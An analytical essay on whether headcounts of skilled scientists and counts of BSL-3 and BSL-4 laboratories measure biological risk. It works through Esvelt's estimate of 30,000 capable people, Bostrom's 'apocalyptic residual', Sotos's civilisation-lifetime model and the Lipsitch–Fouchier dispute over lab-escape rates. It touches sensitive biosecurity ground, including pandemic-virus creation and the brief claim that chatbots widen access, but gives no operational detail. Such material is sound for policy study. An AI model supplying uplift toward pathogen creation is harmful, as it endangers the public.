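# Whether counts of capable people and facilities measure biological risk

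## What is counted, and which risks the counts are meant to measure

A headcount argument is a claim about how large biological risk is, or how fast it is growing, based on the number of people or facilities able to cause harm. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt applies this reasoning to individuals. He warns that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information they need to start a pandemic single-handedly, and he estimates that perhaps 30,000 already have the laboratory skills. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, applies the same reasoning to workplaces. She told the journal *Science* that the risks rise as more laboratories and people work with dangerous pathogens, according to Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*.

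Counting people and facilities is appealing partly because degrees and buildings leave records, and few other numbers are available. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* points out that ISO 35001, the international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories, gives little guidance on how to quantify that risk.

### Three risks under one name

Koblentz (2023), in testimony to a US House committee, described dangers ranging from accidents and inadvertent actions to deliberate misuse. Dividing this range into three parts helps in judging any count, because a count that suits one danger can be nearly useless for another.

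In a laboratory accident, a worker catches an infection or a pathogen escapes without anyone intending harm. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2007 British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which investigators linked to a leak from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment facility. This risk depends on how much work is done with dangerous pathogens and how carefully people do it. The natural unit for measuring it is the lab-year, one laboratory operating for one year.

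Insider misuse is a separate risk, in which a person with authorised access to a facility or its materials decides to cause harm. The size of this risk depends on how many people have that access and how well they are vetted.

An outsider has no such access and has to find the skill, the materials and a place to work. An outsider may still be trained. Seiichi Endo, whom Esvelt discusses, was a graduate-trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme in 1990.

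A new laboratory increases the risk of accidents and the number of insiders, but it barely changes how many outsiders could make a pathogen elsewhere. A new class of virology graduates mostly increases the number of such outsiders, and adds little to the other two risks unless the graduates go on to work with dangerous pathogens. The risks also need different remedies, since background checks don't prevent a leak from a cracked pipe. Lentzos's remark covers both accidents and misuse, whereas Esvelt's figure of 30,000 concerns only deliberate attack.

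### What people actually count

Nobody has a list of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. Every published count is a proxy, something easier to observe that should rise and fall with what it is meant to measure.

Counts of doctorates are a common stand-in for skill because governments publish them by field. *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), lists 91 new American doctorates in virology for 2024, 1,092 in microbiology and immunology combined, and 9,797 in all biological and biomedical sciences. An author can therefore change the total a hundredfold by deciding where the relevant field ends. A doctorate is also only a rough guide to ability, since many of those 9,797 people will never have handled a virus, and experienced technicians without doctorates are not counted. The figures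 cover only one year's new doctorates, so estimating the number of living, practising people takes further assumptions about retirement, emigration and how long an unused skill lasts.

Author counts reflect actual practice more closely. They are counts of the distinct names on a field's papers, which favors people who have worked on a subject recently over people who once qualified in it. But an author list can include a statistician or head of department who did no hands-on work, and much hands-on work never leads to a paper.

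Counts of laboratories are based on biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4. Higher levels require stricter facilities, equipment and working practices. *Preclinical coronavirus studies and pathology* gives seasonal influenza as an example of level 2 work, while the viruses that cause Ebola and Lassa fever belong at level 4. High-containment laboratories are those at levels 3 and 4, usually written BSL-3 and BSL-4. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that a pathogen's official risk group does not automatically determine the biosafety level, because the right precautions also depend on what the staff intend to do with the pathogen.

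Totals differ even for laboratories at the highest biosafety level, BSL-4, which are few and conspicuous. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 69. Garbuglia and colleagues compare that figure with totals of 110 from another survey and 43 from the World Health Organization, and note that no comprehensive international registry exists. Some of the difference is due to definitions. The 69 comprise 51 laboratories in operation, three under construction and 15 planned.

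The disagreement is much wider for BSL-3, even within one country. In *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022) searched about two million English-language articles for BSL-3 work and identified the institutions that hosted it. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, counts the organisations registered with it. Others have tried to count individual laboratories.

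| Who counted | What counts as one | US total |
|---|---|---|
| Schuerger and colleagues | An institution that published BSL-3 work, 2006–2021 | 148 |
| Federal Select Agent Program | A registered organisation with approval for BSL-3 work, 2024 | 181 |
| USA Today, cited by Schuerger and colleagues | A laboratory at BSL-3 or BSL-4 | Over 200 |
| Government Accountability Office, cited by Schuerger and colleagues | A BSL-3 laboratory on the select agent register | Over 1,300 |
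| Muluneh and colleagues, cited by Garbuglia and colleagues | A BSL-3 laboratory | About 1,650 |

The largest figure is eleven times the smallest. Much of the difference must come from the unit counted, since a university with a dozen BSL-3 laboratories counts once in the top row and could count twelve times in the bottom one. The single laboratory is probably the better unit for accidents, because each is a separate place where one can happen. The counts also differ in coverage. Schuerger and colleagues explain that reference and diagnostic laboratories seldom publish, so their method misses many of them, including facilities that US aid helped establish in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia to diagnose tuberculosis.

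A tuberculosis clinic's laboratory and one that studies altered influenza viruses may each add one to a BSL-3 total, though hardly anyone would call them equally dangerous. Laboratories at the same biosafety level also vary widely in size. King's College London found that, among BSL-4 laboratories with a known floor area, nearly half are smaller than a singles tennis court, while nine cover more than 1,000 square metres.

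The count of registered staff is the most reliable of these numbers. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people approved to handle listed agents, and the FBI had run a records check on each of them. During the year those checks identified 18 people whom the law bars from access. The approved staff are close to the right population for measuring insider risk, but the count is still a proxy. The list includes plant diseases and toxins such as ricin, which does not spread from person to person, so some of the 8,902 work with nothing that could start an epidemic. The register also has gaps. Some pathogens that call for BSL-3 precautions are not on the list, and Schuerger and colleagues report that some American laboratories working with BSL-3 pathogens appear on no federal register.

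The number of firms is the loosest proxy for biological risk. Commercial companies made up 17% of the 230 organisations on the American register in 2024, or about 39 firms. This count shows how far work with listed agents has spread beyond universities and government. It doesn't show how many people in each company could do anything dangerous, and it leaves out every biotechnology firm that handles no listed agent.

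### The basic formula

The link between a count and a risk is a multiplication:

**expected harmful events per year = number of people × attempt rate × success probability**

The attempt rate is the chance that one person in the counted group tries to cause mass harm in a given year. The success probability is the chance that an attempt causes the intended harm. A headcount gives the number of people in the group, but not these other two factors.

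The same headcount can produce risks that differ a thousandfold, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one in a million of 30,000 people tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the formula gives 0.0003 events a year, or one in about 3,300 years. If one in ten thousand tries and one attempt in ten succeeds, it gives 0.3 events a year, or roughly one every three years.

The success probability is the chance that someone who tries will succeed, which may differ from the chance for a typical member of the counted group. It is lower if the people who try tend to be less skilled or more isolated than their colleagues, and could be higher if they are unusually determined.

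Accidents need a different calculation because they don't begin with an attempt. The expected number of seriously harmful accidents is the number of lab-years, times the accidents per lab-year, times the chance that an accident does serious harm. A count of laboratories again supplies only the first term.

Fuller models add steps to the basic formula. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses six parameters. They start with the number of actors who have both the resources and the intent, continue through technical and operational success rates, and end with the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Because the first parameter counts only actors who already have the intent, it absorbs part of the attempt rate and should be far smaller than any count of doctorates. The final parameters correct another weakness of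 the basic formula, which counts an outbreak that kills ten people and a pandemic that kills ten million as one event each.

A headcount can therefore track changes in risk only if the attempt rate and the success probability stay fixed, or if someone knows how much they have changed. If the number of people doubles while better vetting halves the attempt rate, the risk stays the same. If the number doubles because the work has become easier, the people already counted are probably more likely to succeed too, so the doubling understates the risk from them. But the newcomers are less skilled, which lowers the average chance of success. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence beyond the count.

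### Level, trend and distribution

People use counts to support three sorts of claim, and each asks something different of the missing factors.

A claim about the level of risk estimates how many events to expect each year. That estimate requires all three factors, and a headcount alone is far from enough. Esvelt does not claim otherwise. He calls the catastrophe he describes neither inevitable nor especially likely, and bases his case on how terrible it would be. His warning is also conditional, since in 2022 he knew of no credible example of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic.

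Estimating the trend in risk requires less information than estimating its level. If the attempt rate and the success probability hold steady, a 10% rise in the count means a 10% rise in risk, whatever their values are. But different counts move in different directions, so an author could choose one to show either a rise or a fall. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex* shows that yearly American doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences rose by 9.4% between 2014 and 2024, while those in microbiology and immunology fell by 3.6%, although a change of field codes in 2021 makes the comparison slightly less exact. The number of organisations on the American select agent register has mostly fallen since 2015. King's College London describes a worldwide boom in BSL-4 construction, with its total rising from 59 in 2021 to 69 at the start of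 2023. Both totals include planned laboratories, which cannot leak, so that increase needs careful interpretation.

Claims about how risk is distributed assume that attempt rates and success probabilities, or accident rates, are similar from place to place. This is often the least plausible assumption. Europe has 26 of the 69 BSL-4 laboratories in the King's College London count, Asia 20 and North America 15. Reading those figures as shares of the world's accident risk assumes that every laboratory is equally well run. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements, so a small share of the laboratories might account for a larger share of the risk.

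Each country's share also depends on the survey. The United States has nearly half the world's BSL-3 laboratories in the survey by Muluneh and colleagues, but only about a third of the institutions that Schuerger and colleagues found. Schuerger and colleagues found only four institutions in Russia, and suggest that Russian scientists may prefer to publish in Russian or that some of the research is secret.

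### The main positions

Those who count capable people argue that if enough individuals can start a pandemic, the danger is serious even when only a tiny fraction want to. Those who count laboratories argue that each new facility adds chances of an accident and gives more people access to pathogens. Some critics of both counts hold that hardly anyone who could cause mass death wants to, so the number of capable people is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. Others object to counting individuals, because capability comes in degrees and often belongs to a team or an organisation. Critics also argue that oversight and access to materials determine what capable people can do. There is a further dispute over whether AI systems help people with little training enough for them to be counted as capable. Some would replace headcounts with measures that track attempts, safeguards or outcomes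 more directly.

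## The case for counting capable people

The argument for counting capable people is that even if only a tiny fraction of them would carry out an attack, a large group may include at least one who would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that if a large number of malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it."

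Amodei worries that people with the motive to cause harm will gain the ability, while Kevin Esvelt worries that a few of the people who already have the ability also have the motive. Both arguments depend on how many people have both. Esvelt's approach is easier to quantify because there are no records of who has the motive.

### Esvelt's 30,000

Esvelt's figure covers people with doctorates who could follow the most straightforward published protocols for producing a virus. He starts with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that American universities awarded over 20 years. He reckons that at least three times as many scientists in more common fields, such as bioengineering and biomedicine, also work with viruses and could follow the protocols, for a total of about 10,000. Because the United States trains about a third of such scientists, he estimates that there are about 30,000 worldwide.

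The step from 2,500 to 10,000 is Esvelt's own judgement, and it quadruples the final estimate. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, he concedes that many virologists study plant or bacterial viruses and may lack the relevant skills, but he thinks people in other fields more than make up for them. He also restates the total as 1,500 new doctorates a year over a 20-year working life. That yearly figure depends on the years chosen. Esvelt's 2,500 implies 125 American virology doctorates a year, whereas the federal count for 2024 was 91. Applying the same steps to 91 a year gives about 22,000 people.

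A year before the Geneva paper, Esvelt (2021) had used a different method and reached a much lower number. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, he told a House subcommittee that over two million people worldwide had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering in 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had a relevant kind of laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to succeed, which leaves just over 5,000 people. He meant both fractions to be cautious but gave no data for either, and the total is sensitive to small changes in them. Using one in ten at each step gives 20,000, and using one in fifty gives 800. The sixfold difference between his 2021 and 2022 totals comes from the change of method, so it is not evidence that the number of capable people grew.

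Both totals leave out capable technicians and students. Esvelt told the subcommittee that there might be about as many of them as there are doctorates, which would roughly double the count. But his figure of 30,000 is for the easiest viruses. In the interview he puts the number of people who could produce a harder group at "single-digit thousands". For the hardest virus he discusses, he guesses a couple of hundred people in the world, if that, which is about 150 times fewer than for the easiest. The large figure is the right one only if a virus able to cause a pandemic turns out to be among the easy ones.

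Esvelt expects the total to grow for two reasons. Universities will keep teaching these skills because the biotechnology industry needs them, and the work is getting easier. For the second reason, he cites a study which found that a typical advance from a leading laboratory took one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and others with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 years to reach high school students. This reason is the stronger one, given that the number of American doctorates in microbiology and immunology fell slightly over the past decade. It is also harder to quantify, because an average across many techniques is a poor predictor of how fast any particular one will spread.

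Esvelt's headline forecast, that tens of thousands of people will be able to start a pandemic within a decade, doesn't depend on either kind of growth, because he thinks enough people already have the skills. In 2022 they lacked knowledge of a virus that would work, and he wrote that the number of skilled would-be attackers doesn't matter until someone publishes one. If being capable includes having this knowledge, the number of capable people was zero and would jump to thousands on the day of publication, which a graph of doctorates would not predict.

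Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, sounds less conditional. He told a Senate committee that "thousands of skilled individuals" can now create infectious viruses, including some "thought likely to cause pandemics". He did not explain how this fits with his statement two years earlier that he knew of no credible example, and he said only that the one virus he discussed at length may or may not cause a pandemic today. In the interview he also argued that chatbots greatly increase the number of people who could plausibly obtain a dangerous virus. In 2026 he and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter pressing Congress to act on the security of DNA synthesis, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*. That remedy is meant to make skilled people less likely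 to succeed without reducing their number.

### Rees's bet with Pinker

The British astronomer Martin Rees made a related prediction two decades before Esvelt's paper. In 2002 he bet $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people, according to *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, which draws on the sixth chapter of his book *Our Final Hour*. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack. He feared attacks by individuals working alone as well as by organised terrorist groups. The number of capable people matters for attacks by individuals because a state can watch a few dozen groups far more easily than it can watch everyone with the right training.

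In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet, for $400. Under slightly revised wording, Rees would win if a single act of bioterror or bioerror caused a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker argued partly that few people are eager for senseless destruction.

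COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, but whether it counts toward the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which scientists and governments still dispute. About 18 months into the pandemic, UnHerd noted that the bet's period had expired without a settlement. Rees (2021) opened an exchange in the *New Statesman*, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, on whether it was time to pick a winner. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, wrote that he expected Rees to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. By Ridley's account, the loser was to send the money to charity at the end of the year, and Rees saw a danger in identifying a villain because it would worsen relations between the United States and China.

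Either outcome of the bet would be poor evidence about the headcount argument. A leak from a research institute would win Rees the money without showing that any lone individual could start a pandemic. A win for Pinker would also show little, because four years is a short time in which to expect a rare event. If the true chance of a deliberate catastrophe were 3% a year, there would be about an 89% chance of four years passing without one.

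### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason to expect that predictions like Rees's will eventually come true. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Banning the research would not have kept the method secret, and banning glass would have failed because glass is everywhere. Many cities would have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, or people who just wanted to see what would happen. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom considers this luck, and he sees no guarantee that biological weapons will be as hard to make.

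Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals and governing itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

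The headcount argument rests particularly on Bostrom's assumption of "diverse motivations". Any large population contains a wide spread of motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If these people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", make up a roughly constant proportion of the population, then as more people gain access to a destructive technology, one of the residual must eventually get it. Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger the world. A few thousand virologists could therefore matter as much as millions of gun owners, because a single success by one virologist might be enough.

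This is a persuasive argument that the residual exists. Endo, the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was a trained person who belonged to it. But the argument doesn't establish how large the residual is. In a large enough population, one person in a thousand and one in a billion both count as "a few", yet the first rate implies a million times more danger.

### The chance of at least one attempt

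The step from a headcount to a probability takes one line of algebra. Suppose that *N* capable people all have the same attempt rate, *p*, and that no one's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that a particular person makes no attempt in a given year is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody does is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

**chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

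The table applies the formula to Esvelt's 30,000 and to a group ten times larger. The attempt rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Attempt rate per person per year | 30,000 capable people | 300,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3% | 26% |
| One in 10 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| One in 100 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |

People worry about the count because risk rises with it across each row of the table. At an attempt rate of one in a million, tenfold growth in the number of capable people raises the chance of an attempt in a given year from 3% to 26%, a change that any government would want to know about. (The chance falls short of 30% because some years would see more than one attempt.) But the risk also depends on the attempt rate, which varies down each column. At one in 100 million, the larger group has only a 0.3% chance of an attempt in a given year,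 a tenth of the smaller group's risk at one in a million. Someone whose estimate of the attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred therefore has more to gain from narrowing it than from counting people more carefully.

Risk accumulates over years just as it does over people. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, the chance of at least one attempt by 30,000 people over ten years is also 26%, the same as for 300,000 people in one year. This gives the headcount argument much of its force, because published knowledge is very hard to withdraw. Even if the number of capable people never grew again, the danger would keep accumulating until defences improved.

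Esvelt estimates a 1% chance each year that somebody will deliberately release a virus able to cause a pandemic once someone has publicised it, and he calls this figure "quite conservative". He does not derive it from his count of 30,000 people. He points instead to Endo and to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs and wrote of the power of biotechnology, and he admits that the number of such people and their odds of success are hard to quantify. Spread across 30,000 people, a 1% annual chance means that each has about a one in three million chance a year of both trying and managing a release. If one attempt in ten succeeded, about one person in 300,000 would try each year. The two historical cases are weak evidence for these rates, because neither involved a successful biological attack on any scale and both would also fit a far lower rate.

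### How long a civilisation lasts

Two authors have extended the same reasoning to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that civilisations learn to engineer biology at about the time they reach space, and destroy themselves when an individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

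Cooper's model counts every living person as capable. It starts with ten billion people, the population grows by 2% a year, and each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of everyone. John Sotos, a physician who built on this work, reports that Cooper found an average of 8,000 years before fewer than 4,000 people remained. But with these inputs, people would release about 1,000 such agents in the first year, so nearly everyone would die at once. The 8,000 years presumably describes how long the survivors would last after civilisation had collapsed. There would be perhaps a few hundred thousand of them, launching so few attacks that births could make up the losses.

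Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, strips the model down to two quantities. *E* is the number of entities, whether individuals, groups or states, that control a means of ending civilisation. *P* is the yearly chance that any one of them triggers it. Civilisation ends at the first trigger, so the chance that it survives for *y* years is:

**C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)**

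This is the formula for at least one attempt turned around to give the chance of none, and extended over many years. Setting *C(y)* to one half gives the median lifetime, the point by which half of all such civilisations would have ended:

**median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)**

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. If ten thousand capable entities each have a one in ten million chance a year of ending civilisation, its median survival time is about 700 years. Even so, it has a 1% chance of ending within the first ten years. If *E* rises by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

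Sotos estimated the number of capable people by searching PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million distinct author names, roughly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more publications. He concludes that the median survival time for human civilisation could be decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for *P*.

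The author counts are real data, but they don't measure *E*, which should include only people who can make and successfully deliver a weapon that no defence can stop. Sotos puts today's value at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control nuclear arsenals. The authors he counts would qualify only if someone discovered a genetic technique that could end civilisation and that most of those authors could use. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms.

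The other input, *P*, is not based on any data. If all 180,000 frequent authors counted, a *P* of one in ten million would give a median of about 39 years, while one in a billion would give about 3,900. The result depends only on the product of the count and *P*, so it is still a guess even if the count is careful. *P* covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice, so it cannot be compared directly with the attempt rates in the table above.

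### Are capable people independent and alike?

All of these calculations treat capable people as interchangeable and independent. Real people differ and influence one another, so it is worth checking how much this simplification affects the results.

Differences between people have little effect on the total yearly risk, provided the average is right. If half of the 30,000 would never attack and the other half each had a two in a million chance, the chance of at least one attempt would still be about 3%. The formula is inaccurate when the differences are extreme. If one person is certain to attack and the rest of the 30,000 never would, the average is one in 30,000, and the formula gives a 63% chance of an attempt when the true chance is 100%. Sotos gives the example of someone who learns the skills specifically in order to end civilisation.

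Graduate numbers are also a poor measure of risk if attackers seek training because they already want to kill. Esvelt thinks a modern Kaczynski would probably train in virology, and he guesses that more than 1,000 zealots worldwide want mass death for its own sake, most of them incapable of original research. If attackers come mainly from this group, the risk depends on how many such people there are and how long the training takes. Another thousand virologists with no wish to attack would add almost nothing to the risk, but easier techniques would add a lot because fewer zealots would give up during training.

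For a given average rate, connections between people usually reduce the chance of at least one attempt. Suppose the 30,000 belonged to 3,000 groups of ten, and everyone in a group acted together or not at all. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would fall from 3% to 0.3%, though an attempt by ten skilled people might be likelier to succeed. Endo's intentions developed along with those of the leaders of his cult, Aum Shinrikyo, so ten virologists there would not have been ten separate chances. A first attack might also inspire imitators, which matters for the total harm but cannot change the chance that a first attack happens. Sotos's model leaves out imitation because it assumes that the first trigger ends civilisation.

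The most serious problem is that some causes act on everyone at once. Publication of a dangerous virus would raise the danger from every skilled person on the same day, and better screening of DNA orders would lower it for all of them. Uncertainty about a single rate that everyone shares has a similar effect on the arithmetic, and it lengthens the expected lifetime. Sotos mistakenly argues that letting *P* vary around an average can only shorten the expected lifetime, which would make his simple model a best case. His argument is correct when *P* varies between people.

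If 30,000 people are each known to have a one in a million chance of making an attempt each year, the chance of at least one attempt in a century is 95%. If the rate they share is instead equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is the same, but the chance over a century drops to about 50%, because at a rate of zero no one makes an attempt. If the rate is zero, a tenfold increase in the number of capable people would make no difference.

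## The case for counting laboratories

Laboratory counts are a better measure of accident risk than of attack risk. An accident needs no intent, so each year that a laboratory works with dangerous pathogens adds some chance of one. Regulators also record infections among laboratory workers, so there is some data on the rate of accidents, unlike the rate of attempted attacks.

In 2014 and 2015 scientists argued over this rate, over the chance that an infected worker starts a wider outbreak, and over how many people such an outbreak would kill. They were debating experiments that made avian influenza viruses spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had paused new funding for such "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, while it studied the risks.

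### From one infection to expected deaths

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and roughly calculated the risk. Lipsitch is an epidemiologist, and Inglesby works on health security.

American laboratories on the federal select agent register reported four infections at BSL-3 between 2004 and 2010. The register listed an average of 292 laboratories a year over those seven years, or 2,044 lab-years in total. The infection rate was therefore about 0.2% per lab-year, or about one infection for every 500 lab-years.

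They used a range of 5% to 60%, taken from published models, for the chance that a worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a global outbreak. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people, in line with past influenza pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a worker's infection, per lab-year | 0.2% |
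| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per lab-year | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths, per lab-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million |

Expected deaths are an average across lab-years. Nearly every lab-year would have no deaths, and a very rare one would have millions. The figure of 2 million deaths is probably an error. The inputs multiply to between about 17 million and 1.6 billion, and the lower end of the expected deaths fits 17 million much better. Most of the final range comes from the fatality rate, which alone varies sixtyfold.

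The table's single figure for the accident rate is also uncertain. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers had three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with five full-time workers would have about a 5% chance of an infection each year, 25 times the select agent figure.

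Lipsitch and Inglesby call 0.2% a minimum, because the 2,044 lab-years include work at BSL-2 and BSL-4 while they counted only the four infections at BSL-3. But 0.2% may be too high for an individual laboratory. They describe the laboratories in the denominator as "registered entities", and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), counted 1,356 BSL-3 laboratories on the same register. If an organisation with several laboratories counted once among the 292, the rate for each laboratory would be nearer 0.05%. Multiplying 0.2% by a count of individual laboratories would then predict about four times too many infections.

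The estimate of deaths applies even more narrowly, only to laboratories working with virulent influenza viruses that spread easily between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe such work as a tiny portion of infectious disease research, so multiplying the estimate by the number of BSL-3 laboratories in the country would be a gross error.

### From one laboratory to many

A small yearly risk of escape adds up across many laboratories and many years. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) calculated the chance of at least one escape using the same formula as for the chance of at least one attack, with lab-years in place of people. They assumed that ten laboratories would research potentially pandemic influenza viruses for ten years, or 100 lab-years. If the risk of escape is 0.2% per lab-year, the chance of at least one escape is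 18%. In their worst case, the risk is 2.4% per lab-year, which raises that chance to 91%, and an escape has a 30% chance of causing a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic over the ten years is then 27%.

The 2.4% is a weak basis for that worst case. It comes from a government risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of a foot-and-mouth release at over 70% in 50 years. That estimate is for a virus reaching livestock, not a worker catching influenza. The Department of Homeland Security later cut its 50-year estimate to 0.11%, but a National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on overly optimistic rates of human error.

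The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had done some of the ferret experiments, thought these rates were far too high for a laboratory like his. In his January 2015 paper, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he began with the same select agent reports but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus. He took the rate for viruses to be less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with approved access. He then reduced this rate tenfold for his laboratory's equipment and training, by a further 65% for vaccination, and by a further 80% for antiviral drugs given after any exposure. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

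He reduced his estimate of the chance of onward spread in the same way. He assumed that an infected worker who had been vaccinated and treated would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would cut contacts a hundredfold, and that the virus would spread half as well as a pandemic strain. With these reductions, he estimated that a worker would infect someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a pandemic, even though both estimates started from the same federal data.

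In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to Fouchier's statistics. He had dropped the bacterial infections from the numerator but left the years of bacterial work in the denominator. He had also treated zero observed infections as a rate below one in 2,044 lab-years. By the usual rule, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is three, not one, divided by the number of lab-years. Even with all 2,044 lab-years in the denominator, that limit is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to correct.

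They called the tenfold reduction for equipment and training arbitrary. Many of the workers in the original data already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits counted them twice. They thought vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. Precautions in one laboratory also don't protect people in another. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), dangerous material had left high containment because staff mistakenly thought it was safe.

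Another weakness in Fouchier's multiplication is that his safeguards can fail together, because antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester quote a simulation in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of never being detected. If that range held for Fouchier's laboratory, quarantine could cut the risk by at most about twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold he assumed. His argument that an average rate hides large differences between laboratories is stronger, and it also applies to headcounts.

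Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, argued that risk should be judged across all the laboratories doing the research, which he guessed might number 30. He calculated the chance of at least one escape over ten years at three rates.

| Chance of an escape per lab-year | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, from the select agent reports | 2% | 45% |
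| 0.02%, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with extra precautions | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.0001%, from Fouchier's analysis | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz thought even the lowest rate was unacceptable. If one escape in ten caused a pandemic that killed 140 million people, that rate would mean about 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. No ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths.

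In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) answered that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous safety practices. He also conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that his tenfold reduction needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* gives a later count of 14 laboratories as of 2017, which falls between his and Klotz's.

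Klotz and Fouchier thus differed by a factor of about five on the number of laboratories, which an accurate count would have settled. They differed more on two questions that a count would not have settled, by a factor of 2,000 on the infection rate, if Klotz's figure is the one from the select agent reports, and by a factor of about 10,000 on the chance of onward spread.

### The accident record

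Better records of past accidents could narrow the larger disagreements. The select agent reports are among the most systematic records, because the law requires registered laboratories to report every theft, loss, exposure or release. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) states that CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 of them, about one in 58, involved an infected worker. Nobody died and no worker infected anyone else. A count of releases would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of infections, and several more steps separate an infection from an epidemic.

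Garbuglia and colleagues cite a review of incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, published in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024. It found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Procedural errors by staff caused 69% of the cases. Calculating a rate per lab-year would require a worldwide count of laboratories over the same 22 years, and no such count exists.

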